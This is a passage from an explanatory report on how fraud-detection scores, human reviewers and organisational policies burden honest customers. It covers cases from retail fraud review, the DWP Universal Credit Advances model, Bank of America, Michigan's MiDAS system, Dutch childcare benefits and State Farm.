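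The analyst sees the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the purchase, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who investigates further and may contact the customer. A buyer who has just moved house or is sending a gift abroad may therefore get a chance to explain only if the first analyst is unsure and escalates the case. About 15% of reviewed purchases are fraudulent, so most people under review are honest.

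The researchers judged the analysts' decisions by their cost to the retailer. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks penalties and more fraud attempts. They assumed that a wrongly declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, which would lose the retailer future sales worth three times the price. A wrong decline then costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. By the cost rule, the retailer does best if analysts decline any purchase with a fraud probability above 0.8 / (0.8 + 3), or 21%, although 79% of the purchases at that threshold are genuine.

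This calculation leaves out the customer's own losses. If customers in one group had no other shop to go to, fewer of them would leave after a wrong decline, so such mistakes would cost the retailer less.

### Two experiments with the same analysts

Three professional analysts who review this retailer's purchases took part in two experiments on past cases. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts initially saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score. Half of the purchases in the samples were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline. Amarasinghe and colleagues, whose team shared members with the first, repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15%, more purchases and the option to escalate.

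| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the sample | 50% | 15% |
| Correct decisions, data only | 62% | 77% |
| Correct decisions, with the score | 51% | 82% |
| Genuine purchases declined, data only | 16% | 19% |
| Genuine purchases declined, with the score | 20% | 12% |
| Fraud caught, data only | 36% | 49% |
| Fraud caught, with the score | 25% | 49% |
| Average time, data only | 60 seconds | 79 seconds |
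| Average time, with the score | 45 seconds | 51 seconds |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but in the first it reduced their accuracy to chance level. On a small set of purchases that all three reviewed, they agreed 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it, so a customer's result would depend more on which analyst opened the case.

The second experiment is better evidence about ordinary work because the analysts saw a realistic mix of cases. The fall in accuracy in the first was also only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Error rates are more informative than accuracy in the second, since an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time. Of every 1,000 purchases, 850 were genuine. Analysts wrongly declined about 159 of these without the score and 102 with it, and caught about 74 of the 150 frauds either way. Honest customers gained most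 from the score. The retailer's main measure, its losses from wrong decisions, hardly changed, at 9.5% of possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it.

Part of the gain in speed came from escalating fewer purchases, which was worse for customers. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. For every 1,000 reviews, about 37 fewer purchases reached the senior analyst who might have phoned the buyer.

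In the second experiment, explanations slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds without improving any decision, and lists of randomly chosen features worked just as well as the real explanations. But the analysts were certain of up to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Both experiments had only three analysts. They always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the speed they gained with it. Neither experiment compared groups of customers, so evidence about the effect on fairness has to come from elsewhere.

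### Deferring to the score and overriding it unevenly

Automation bias is relying on a computer's output more than it deserves, and algorithm aversion is distrusting it too much. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes two errors that follow from automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, which in fraud detection leaves a victim unprotected. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it, which blocks an honest customer. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, regards such habits as predictable among fraud examiners under pressure and wants agencies to design for them when they introduce a tool.

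Deference has an awkward effect on comparisons between groups. Let w be the share of wrongly flagged cases in which the analyst simply accepts the score, and u the share that the analyst would uphold after a proper look. For each group,

P(not cleared | flagged) = w + (1 − w) × u

The invented bank failed to clear 10% of group A's wrongly flagged payments and 40% of group B's. Suppose analysts now do the checking and get the same results when they look properly.

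| | Not cleared, A | Not cleared, B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts always look properly | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |
| They defer in half of all cases | 55% | 70% | 1.3 |
| They always defer | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| They defer in 20% of A's cases and 50% of B's, and are equally good when they look (u = 10%) | 28% | 55% | 2.0 |

Blind deference makes the two groups equal by blocking everybody, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would prefer it to careful review. In the last row, the whole gap comes from analysts giving A's customers the benefit of the doubt more often. Judges in Kentucky produced a similar gap when they responded differently to the same risk assessment.

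People catch some of a model's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and decide which reports to investigate. The hotline's model uses administrative records to estimate how likely an investigation is to end with the child's removal from home. Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

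A likely reason is that the call workers had information the model lacked. They had the caller's account, drew on experience, and pursued some reports despite low scores. At the retailer, by contrast, Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model may have picked up the same signals as the analysts, so its scores gave them no new information. An analyst who reads the same records as the model is less likely to notice its mistakes than one who talks to the customer.

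Organisations can also measure whether reviewers hold one group to a harsher standard. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook examined its human labellers as well as its models, using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. In its standard form, the theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of suspicion. Impressions of genuine and fraudulent cases follow two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer upholds any case above a personal threshold. With z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it,

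separation = z(share of fraud upheld) − z(share of genuine cases upheld)

leaning = −½ × [z(share of fraud upheld) + z(share of genuine cases upheld)]

Separation measures how well the reviewer can tell fraud from genuine cases. The reviewer's leaning is zero if they are equally prone to both errors and negative if they are quick to uphold. The figures below are invented.

| | Fraud upheld | Genuine cases upheld | Separation | Leaning |
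|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Group B, first possibility | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Group B, second possibility | 66% | 34% | 0.82 | 0 |

In both versions of group B, analysts uphold 34% of the alerts against honest customers, compared with 20% in group A. In the first version, they can judge B's cases well but require less evidence to uphold an alert, so the bank should correct their standard. In the second, they find B's cases harder to judge and need better information. The calculation requires knowing reliably which cases were fraudulent, so a bank that has only its analysts' verdicts cannot do it.

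### More alerts than hours

At the retailer's average times, a staff member can review about 45 purchases an hour without the score and about 70 with it. Seeing the score may lead analysts to defer to it, but it also lets them reach customers who would otherwise wait. This trade-off matters most at banks like those Shen and Kurshan describe, where specialists never get to many of the alerts.

When analysts cannot review every alert, the order of the queue decides who gets a review. Suppose a bank has 600 alerts from group A and 400 from group B in a day, and analysts have time for 700, starting with the largest payments. If B's payments are smaller, analysts might reach 500 of A's alerts and only 200 of B's. Half of B's alerts would get no review, compared with a sixth of A's. If the bank holds unreviewed payments, B's honest customers wait longest. If it releases them, thieves who target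 B get through more often. Even-handed analysts would not change either result, because the order of the queue creates the gap before they open a case.

Learning to defer is a method for using scarce review time better. An algorithm estimates, for each case, the expected cost of letting the model decide and the expected cost of giving the case to each analyst. It then chooses the cheapest allocation that respects everyone's workload. With c(i, j) for the expected cost if decision-maker j handles case i, a(i, j) = 1 if the algorithm assigns the case that way and 0 if not, and K(j) for the number of cases that analyst j can take, it minimises

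the sum of a(i, j) × c(i, j) over all cases and decision-makers

subject to each case going to exactly one decision-maker and no analyst j receiving more than K(j).

Take three payments and one free slot with an analyst:

| | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the analyst decides | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 | €40 | €35 | €5 |
| Payment 2 | €30 | €5 | €25 |
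| Payment 3 | €8 | €6 | €2 |

A bank that reviews its riskiest cases first would send the analyst payment 1, which is nearly as hard for a person to judge as for the model. Under learning to defer, it would send payment 2 instead.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticises the usual form of learning to defer, in which one model predicts and another decides when to hand a case to a person, for ignoring how much work people can do. The paper's own system, DeCCaF, assigns all cases together under capacity limits and can be trained on limited data. The paper introduces a realistic fraud detection test for it, but the analysts are synthetic. Tests of this kind are good for comparing ways of allocating work, but they are weaker evidence about how tired or biased analysts behave.

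The method can also take analyst review away from the people who need it most. If analysts judge group B's cases poorly because they have little information about B's customers, the algorithm will estimate that reviewing those cases saves almost nothing, so it will leave them to the model and assign the analysts to group A. This allocation has the lowest cost, given how badly the analysts do with group B. A bank could prevent this outcome by requiring analysts to review a minimum share of each group's alerts, and by counting the customer's losses in c(i, j) as well as its own.

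### When the reviewer is also a model

An organisation could give the whole queue to an AI agent, a program that can look up records, send messages and decide on an alert by itself. The agent would not run out of time, so the backlog and its uneven effects could disappear. How well it protected honest customers would depend on whether it made the same mistakes as the scoring model.

The invented bank wrongly flags 3,000 genuine payments. If a second model wrongly upholds 10% of these flags, the bank will block 300 genuine payments. But a second model that learned from the same labels and reads the same records will tend to find the same payments suspicious. If it upheld 60% of the flags, the bank would block 1,800 genuine payments while reporting that a second model had checked every alert. To detect this problem, the bank would have to measure how often the second model corrects the first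 model's mistakes, because the second model's accuracy on ordinary payments would not reveal it.

A human analyst who sees only the model's inputs adds little independent evidence, while an agent that asks the customer for a receipt and can read it adds some. Group B's customers would still lose out if the agent could reach them only through the app they don't have.

A model is easier to test for uneven treatment than a person is. An auditor can give a model the same alert a thousand times and change only the customer's nationality, whereas an analyst would soon notice the repetition. But any bias the test misses will affect every case the model reviews, while the analysts on a team of thirty have different habits, so their biases vary.

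Many organisations would probably keep a person to approve the agent's recommendations. That person would read a fluent written case for blocking the payment, a more elaborate version of the explanations that made the retailer's analysts more confident but no more accurate. Courts distinguish between reviewing a decision and merely signing it.

### The Universal Credit Advances model

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) designed its review process to keep analysts from deferring to the model. The department pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In 2024-25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

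Claimants once had to attend an interview before receiving an advance. After the department opened online applications, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months. In 2021 the department introduced a model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record, states that the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests.

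The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines each one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with the same title as the record, describes two precautions. Staff do not see a risk rating or learn that the model made the referral, so they cannot defer to its score. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, so staff cannot safely assume that every case in the queue is suspicious.

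The precautions also make the results more credible, because staff were not simply agreeing with a score when they refused the model's referrals 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. The department describes that sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This cannot be an unweighted half-and-half mixture, because the ratio would then be at most 2, even if staff refused no low-risk requests.

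Hiding the rating does not stop staff from applying their own assumptions. They still review all the relevant information about a claimant, and they may be warier of foreign documents or accents. Refusal rates for the random cases in each group could reveal this, but the department has published only the overall comparison.

### Equal precision, unequal burden

The department compared groups in 2024-25 by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then refused the referred requests. It gives only ratios to a comparison group, such as UK nationals or people aged 35 to 44, and not the underlying rates. But the ratios are enough to work out something about honest claimants. Let R be a group's referral ratio, s its refusal ratio and q the share of the comparison group's referrals that staff refuse. If every refusal is correct, the rate of false referrals per request, compared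 with the other group's, is

R × (1 − s × q) / (1 − q)

When s is 1 or less, the fraction is at least 1, so the answer is at least R. The last two columns show the result for two possible values of q.

| Group, and comparison group | Referred (R) | Refused after referral (s) | False referrals if q = 10% | False referrals if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
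| Aged 16–24, aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34, aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54, aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65, aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.93 | 3.98 |
| Couples, single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness, did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Staff refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as from UK nationals, so the model treated the two groups alike by the standard of equal precision. Honest non-UK nationals were still at least 2.27 times as likely to have a request wrongly referred. The ratio of the two refusal rates, 0.97, is not significantly different from 1, so the true figure could be slightly below 2.27, but not by enough to matter. People aged 55 to 65 fared worse on both measures, because the model referred them 2.8 times as often and was right much less often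 when it did. The referral ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

If fraud were more common among requests in one group, one would expect equal precision alongside unequal false referrals. DWP argues that fraud is not evenly spread, and adds that criminals misrepresent their circumstances, so a high rate does not mean that people in the group cheat more. The gap for non-UK nationals therefore does not prove discrimination, but it does mean that honest claimants are harmed because they resemble the people, or the false identities, that the model is meant to detect.

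The department's test for a "good" outcome is harder to defend. A group passes when its two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. Couples pass because the model refers them a little less often than single claimants and staff refuse them much less often, and the department counted this result as a sign that the model was working. But a referral of a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be right as a referral of a single claimant. If staff refuse more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals, couples face more false referrals per request than single claimants.

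### Does a person always decide?

DWP calls human decision-making the ultimate safeguard, since no request is refused automatically. This addresses the risk that a model might wrongly refuse someone by itself, but not the referral gaps, because the model alone selects which requests need a person's approval, and the wait begins when a request is selected.

The wait is usually short. Half of all requests that no fraud control stopped were paid on the same day, while requests that the model referred and staff approved had a median delay of one day, the same as for other fraud controls. One day is a small burden compared with interviewing everyone, but it falls on people who asked for money because they cannot wait. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes honest people whom staff wrongly refused.

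Claimants can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model. Hiding the model's role from staff protects their judgement, but it also means that the employee handling a case cannot tell the claimant why it was selected for review.

### Refusals as proof of fraud

The refusal ratios also assume that refused requests were fraudulent. The department counts a referral as correct whenever the employee refuses the advance, and describes these requests as confirmed to be fraudulent. But under its own rules, a refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the claim for Universal Credit. Some refusals may result from missing evidence or a misunderstanding.

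Suppose staff refuse 100 of every 1,000 referrals from each of two groups. Among UK nationals, 90 of the refused requests are fraudulent and 10 come from honest people who could not produce a document in time. Among non-UK nationals, whose documents are harder to check, 50 are fraudulent and 50 are honest. The published ratio would be 1, although 9% of referrals would be correct for UK nationals and 5% for non-UK nationals. The false referral ratios in the table would then be too low.

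Wrongful refusals can also distort the model, because it learns from past outcomes and so has the selective labels problem. The department could test its assumption by having a second team re-examine some refusals in each group without knowing the first decision, and by checking how many refused claimants later received Universal Credit without difficulty.

### Savings, critics and what came next

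The department credited the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud. Schofield (2025), its most senior official, reported the model's direct savings in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the parliamentary committee that scrutinises public spending. They were less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is at most about £1.7 million a year, or 0.2% of the value of advances in 2024-25. He argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more. He also said that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud and could only estimate it at between nothing and £60 million.

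The number of honest people delayed in the process that led to the 7,000 refusals depends on the share of referrals that staff refuse. If staff refuse a tenth, the model wrongly referred about 21,000 people a year, and if they refuse half, about 2,300. The department has published neither that share nor the number of referrals.

Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the department would not say whether the savings exceeded what it had spent on the model, and that it withheld 17 fields of the official record because it said they could help fraudsters. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that the low savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Amnesty International objected that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Age was the only protected characteristic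 the department measured, because too few claimants whom the model rated high-risk had answered the department's equality questions. The department maintains that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. The department instead judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and promised in July 2025 to retrain it to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. Trendall expected an effectiveness assessment to give details of the retraining. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) discusses that assessment. The letter is dated 10 July 2026, and the committee published it on 3 September.

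In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK after Brexit, closed its own inquiry. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records no further action, after officials used classified information to assure the IMA that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. This assurance has some value, since the IMA visited the department and saw material that the public cannot see. But a model that omits nationality can still use proxies for it, and the gap of 2.27 appeared in a model that, on this account, does not use nationality. The decision also covers only citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, while the department's figure covers all non-UK nationals.

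Parliament has had little more success in obtaining figures. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what proportion staff upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that no AI or machine-learning model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no rates. This may be literally true, since the Advances model refers requests to staff for review, but it omits the step where the groups diverge.

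Less than a month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose existing claims for review. The department again promised that staff would make all the decisions. Being chosen is harder on a claimant here than it is with an advance. Big Brother Watch reports that in the existing programme of Targeted Case Reviews, the department demands documents with little explanation, and one man said this had put him under serious "psychological strain". An honest claimant goes through this before staff decide in their favour, so a referral gap as large as the one for advances would do more harm, however fairly staff judged the evidence.

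## Blocked payments, frozen accounts and putting mistakes right

Being asked for documents is one of the milder consequences a claimant can face after a wrong flag. The table lists the main consequences, roughly in order of severity, and who is likely to find each one hardest to resolve.

| Consequence | What an honest customer loses | Who will struggle most to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra verification | Minutes, if the check works | People without a smartphone or with a new number |
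| Declined payment | One purchase | People with a single card and no cash |
| Frozen account | All the money in it | People without savings, or without hours to spend on the phone |
| Closed account | The place where wages or benefits arrive | People with unusual identity documents |
| Shared fraud marker | Accounts and loans at other firms | People with many past addresses, or who never learn of the marker |
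| Demand for repayment | Money they have already spent | People without savings, old records or a good command of the official language |

The order is only rough, since a declined payment for medicine can do more harm than closing an account the customer hardly used.

There is little evidence on the two mildest consequences. The best comes from *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees British payment systems. APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that the customer makes personally, often after being tricked by a criminal. The evaluation found that banks' tighter controls on these scams had caused some extra friction, mainly for crypto purchases, payments abroad, suspected mule accounts (which criminals use to pass on stolen money) and possibly for vulnerable customers,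 but it found little sign of wider harm to consumers. Migrants who send money to relatives would probably face these checks more often than most people, but knowing which payments are checked does not show how many honest customers fail the checks.

### Duration and severity

The chain formula left out how long a harm lasts and how much it costs, and an auditor needs both to compare groups properly. For wrongly frozen accounts in group g,

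expected harm per honest customer = P(frozen | g) × (one-off loss + days frozen × loss per day)

The total is the sum of the same product for every consequence. Suppose a bank has a million honest customers in each of two groups and wrongly freezes ten accounts a day in each group, and that the freezes cause no one-off loss.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts wrongly frozen in a year | 3,650 | 3,650 |
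| Average length of a freeze | 2 days | 20 days |
| Average loss per day | €10 | €25 |
| Loss per frozen customer | €20 | €500 |
| Total loss in a year | €73,000 | €1,825,000 |
| Accounts frozen at any one moment | 20 | 200 |

Wrongful freezes are equally likely in both groups, but group B loses 25 times as much because its freezes last 10 times as long and its daily loss is 2.5 times as large. The freezes might last longer because group B's customers have to prove their identity by post, and the daily loss might be larger because fewer of them have savings.

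The last row follows from Little's law, the result in queueing theory that the average number of people in a queue equals the number who join each day times the average number of days they stay. The bank can check this with two counts, without estimating customers' losses. A monthly count of new freezes would show no difference between the groups, but a count of accounts currently frozen would show a tenfold difference.

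Averages can still mislead. Thirty people losing access for a day each and one tenant losing it for thirty days both add up to thirty days, but the tenant may miss the rent while the others are only inconvenienced. The formula also understates the harm if the customers who wait longest also lose the most per day. An average based only on closed cases leaves out everyone who is still waiting.

### Bank of America's unemployment cards

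During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states onto prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of the cards, and American law requires a bank to investigate when a customer reports a theft. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces that law, found that the bank failed to meet this requirement. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

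Until late September 2020, the bank's investigators might compare the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at cash machine footage, or contact the cardholder. After a surge in reports, the bank replaced these steps with a filter of three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that nothing had gone wrong, refused the refund and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to any money the thief had left. The bank also refused new benefit payments into frozen accounts. In an internal presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that finding real fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

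Getting the money back was hardest in California, where the bank generally made people prove their identity again through the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of incoming calls. The bank met the department dozens of times that summer without mentioning the planned filter. The bank did not tell customers in its refusal letters that it had frozen their accounts, and some customers never received any notice of the freeze.

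Reporting a theft was also difficult. Californians could not do it online or at a branch, and in May and June 2020 cardholders across the country waited nearly two hours on average to reach the staff who could take a report. The wait would have been harder for people with a new job, small children or a limited phone plan. Until March 2021 the bank let people skip the queue only if their complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

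The freezes lasted weeks and sometimes months. Some people paid late fees, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. The CFPB counted about 188,000 refused reports from people it believed the bank had wrongly turned down. The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated and refunded, and took the money back.

From 18 March 2021 the bank used the same filter but responded to a flag by blocking the customer's card, and lifted the block once the customer had proved their identity directly to the bank. Until June it still refused refunds on the filter's results alone. A flagged person was just as likely to be innocent in April as in February, but had a much quicker way to regain access to their money, an improvement that no test of the filter's error rates would have detected.

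The bank had to repay the stolen money it had wrongly refused to refund, add a lump sum for the harm done by the freeze, and offer an independent review to anyone who could show a larger loss. It had to search for the current addresses of people whose payments came back, and could not ask them to give up any legal rights in return. It also had to stop refusing reports or freezing these accounts based solely on an automated filter's result. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and put the total fines, including those from the bank's other federal regulator, at $225 million.

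JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million* describes a similar case to Bank of America's, a December 2023 order against a Minneapolis bank. The bank had widened its criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020 and, according to the CFPB, wrongly froze the cards of tens of thousands of people on unemployment benefits. Like Bank of America, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

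### Closed accounts and shared markers

A bank may close an account after freezing it. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks treat customers, reviewed why firms refused or closed accounts. Some firms cited "non-specific financial crime concerns", which could mean worry about a whole group of customers or about the cost of checking them. Others would not accept alternative forms of identification. These refusals come from policy, and a bank could make them without scoring anyone.

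The poorest customers have the fewest alternatives. Britain guarantees a basic account to people who do not qualify for an ordinary one, but The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report* gives refusal rates of up to 35.7% in the middle range of the FCA's data. Firms gave financial crime and inactive accounts as their main reasons for refusing, suspending or closing accounts. The published figures do not separate people who had done something wrong from people who only looked suspicious.

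A fraud marker passes one firm's suspicion of a person on to other firms. Cifas, a British fraud prevention organisation, runs a shared National Fraud Database, where members record cases and check applicants. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that members filed more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year. Many of these involve stolen identities, so the person named may be a victim. A "misuse of facility" case is an accusation, usually that customers used their own accounts dishonestly. Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* reports more than 206,000 such cases in 2025, up 43% in a year. Gherson also states that wrong markers are still common, but it is a law firm that challenges markers for clients, so this claim deserves some caution. If even one in fifty of the 2025 accusations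 were wrong, about 4,100 innocent people would have received a marker that year.

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Its decision *DRN-5972798* explains that, to record a marker for misuse of facility, a firm needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted an identifiable fraud, and clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. A high score alone would probably fail this test, because it shows only that a case resembles past frauds. But the test does not require firms to judge each customer individually, according to *DRN-6276164*. This makes for consistency, but it also leaves out how much harm a marker would do to a particular person.

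Markers stay for up to six years, or three for people under 21, as *DRN-5786086*, a dispute over the timing of a marker, illustrates. People may not find out until another firm turns them away. In *DRN-5984856*, a customer who had trouble opening accounts elsewhere discovered two markers from HSBC. The Service's investigator sided with the bank because the customer had left a previous address off an application, a finding she disputed. Renters who move often have more addresses to list than homeowners, and so more chances to leave one out.

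One finding against a customer can also lead to others. In *DRN-6249413*, a Barclays customer disputed more than 100 payments. The bank gave him a temporary refund, then held him responsible for the payments and took the money back after he had spent it, which left his account overdrawn. When he did not clear the debt, the bank recorded a default, closed the account and referred him to Cifas. If he was telling the truth about the payments, a single wrong decision lost him the stolen money and his account, and damaged his credit record and his standing with other banks. Counting these as separate errors would hide their common cause, and correcting only one would leave the others in place. He repaid the debt in February 2025, and Barclays later accepted that it should have removed the default at that point.

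Compensation tends to be small. In *DRN-6003168*, a firm admitted in 2025 that a marker from 2022 was a mistake, deleted it and offered £150. In *DRN-6168203*, the ombudsman thought £200 was enough because the customer had not shown that he lost a mortgage "solely" because of a marker. Few people could meet that standard, since lenders seldom have just one reason for refusing. The Bank of America order avoided this problem by giving everyone affected a lump sum and asking for evidence only from those who claimed more.

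### Repayment demands in Michigan and the Netherlands

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' records with employers' reports and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty was four times the disputed sum on top of repayment, so a person wrongly accused over $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest. The agency could take wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

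The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made without human involvement up to August 2015, and concluded that about 93% were wrong. When staff had taken some part, about 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still very bad for a process that accuses people. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later, while parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, officials applied an all-or-nothing rule: if parents could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the full year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered 90% of it (€10,800) and the parents paid €1,000 of their €1,200 share. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would cover 90% of the €11,800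 actually paid and reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed €10,800, sixty times as much. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it considered deliberately or grossly at fault.

From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the tax authority's treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government then promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

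Parents caught up in the scandal could appeal, and many did, although Narayanan cites it as an example of automated accusation without a chance to appeal. An appeal helps only if the judge can apply a fairer rule than the official did, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

### Score, rule or policy

These cases differ in how much of the harm came from a model.

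| Case | How the organisation selected people | What made the harm severe |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | A filter of three indicators | A policy of freezing accounts without investigation, and sending people to an overloaded state agency |
| Michigan | Rules that matched records | Treating silence as fraud, and a fourfold penalty |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly a risk score that used nationality | Reclaiming a full year's benefit over a small error |
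| British fraud markers | A firm's own finding of misuse | A policy of sharing the finding for up to six years |

Only the Dutch case clearly involved a learned score, and there the effects of the score and the policy multiplied. If the score had doubled a non-Dutch parent's chance of a check, and the policy had multiplied the debt by 60, that parent's expected debt would have been 120 times what it would have been under neutral selection and a proportionate rule. Removing nationality from the model would have reduced this to 60 times, while changing only the rule would have reduced it to twice. The doubling is hypothetical, but changing the rule would have reduced the debt more under any plausible figure, because a score can only change who is selected, while the policy determined what happened to everyone selected.

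A score that puts one group under suspicion twice as often as another is discriminatory even when the debts are small. A harsh rule is also easier to keep in place when it mostly affects people with little political influence.

### Extra scrutiny of insurance claims

An insurer can also harm honest customers without refusing their claims. In December 2022 Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm under the Fair Housing Act for herself and similar policyholders. She alleged that State Farm's software for predicting which claims might be fraudulent was biased against Black homeowners, and that they had to go through more steps before they were paid as a result.

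The *Class Action Complaint* (2022) against State Farm relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white homeowners. Carrier Management reports that the suit alleges Black policyholders needed more contacts with the insurer and had to submit more paperwork. The suit also cites State Farm's relationship with a claims software company whose partner, FRISS, sells a fraud score. State Farm replied that the suit does not reflect its values and that it is committed to treating customers fairly.

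If the allegations are true, an audit of refused claims could find no racial gap, because the harm comes from delay. Delay is harder on households without savings, which cannot repair a leaking roof while the insurer asks for another estimate. The survey can show that Black homeowners had more trouble but not why, because a fraud score, an adjuster's habits or a difference in the kinds of damage could each produce the same answers. Telling these causes apart requires State Farm's records of which claims its software flagged and what staff did next.

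The plaintiffs have made slow progress towards obtaining those records. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that in September 2023 the judge dismissed several claims but let the central one proceed, because the plaintiffs had plausibly connected State Farm's policy with the racial disparities. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations were strong enough for the case to continue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* adds that the court limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to the tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. In January 2025 the court refused the plaintiffs' request to force State Farm to hand over more evidence. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey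 sued, and no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

### Refunds for people tricked into paying

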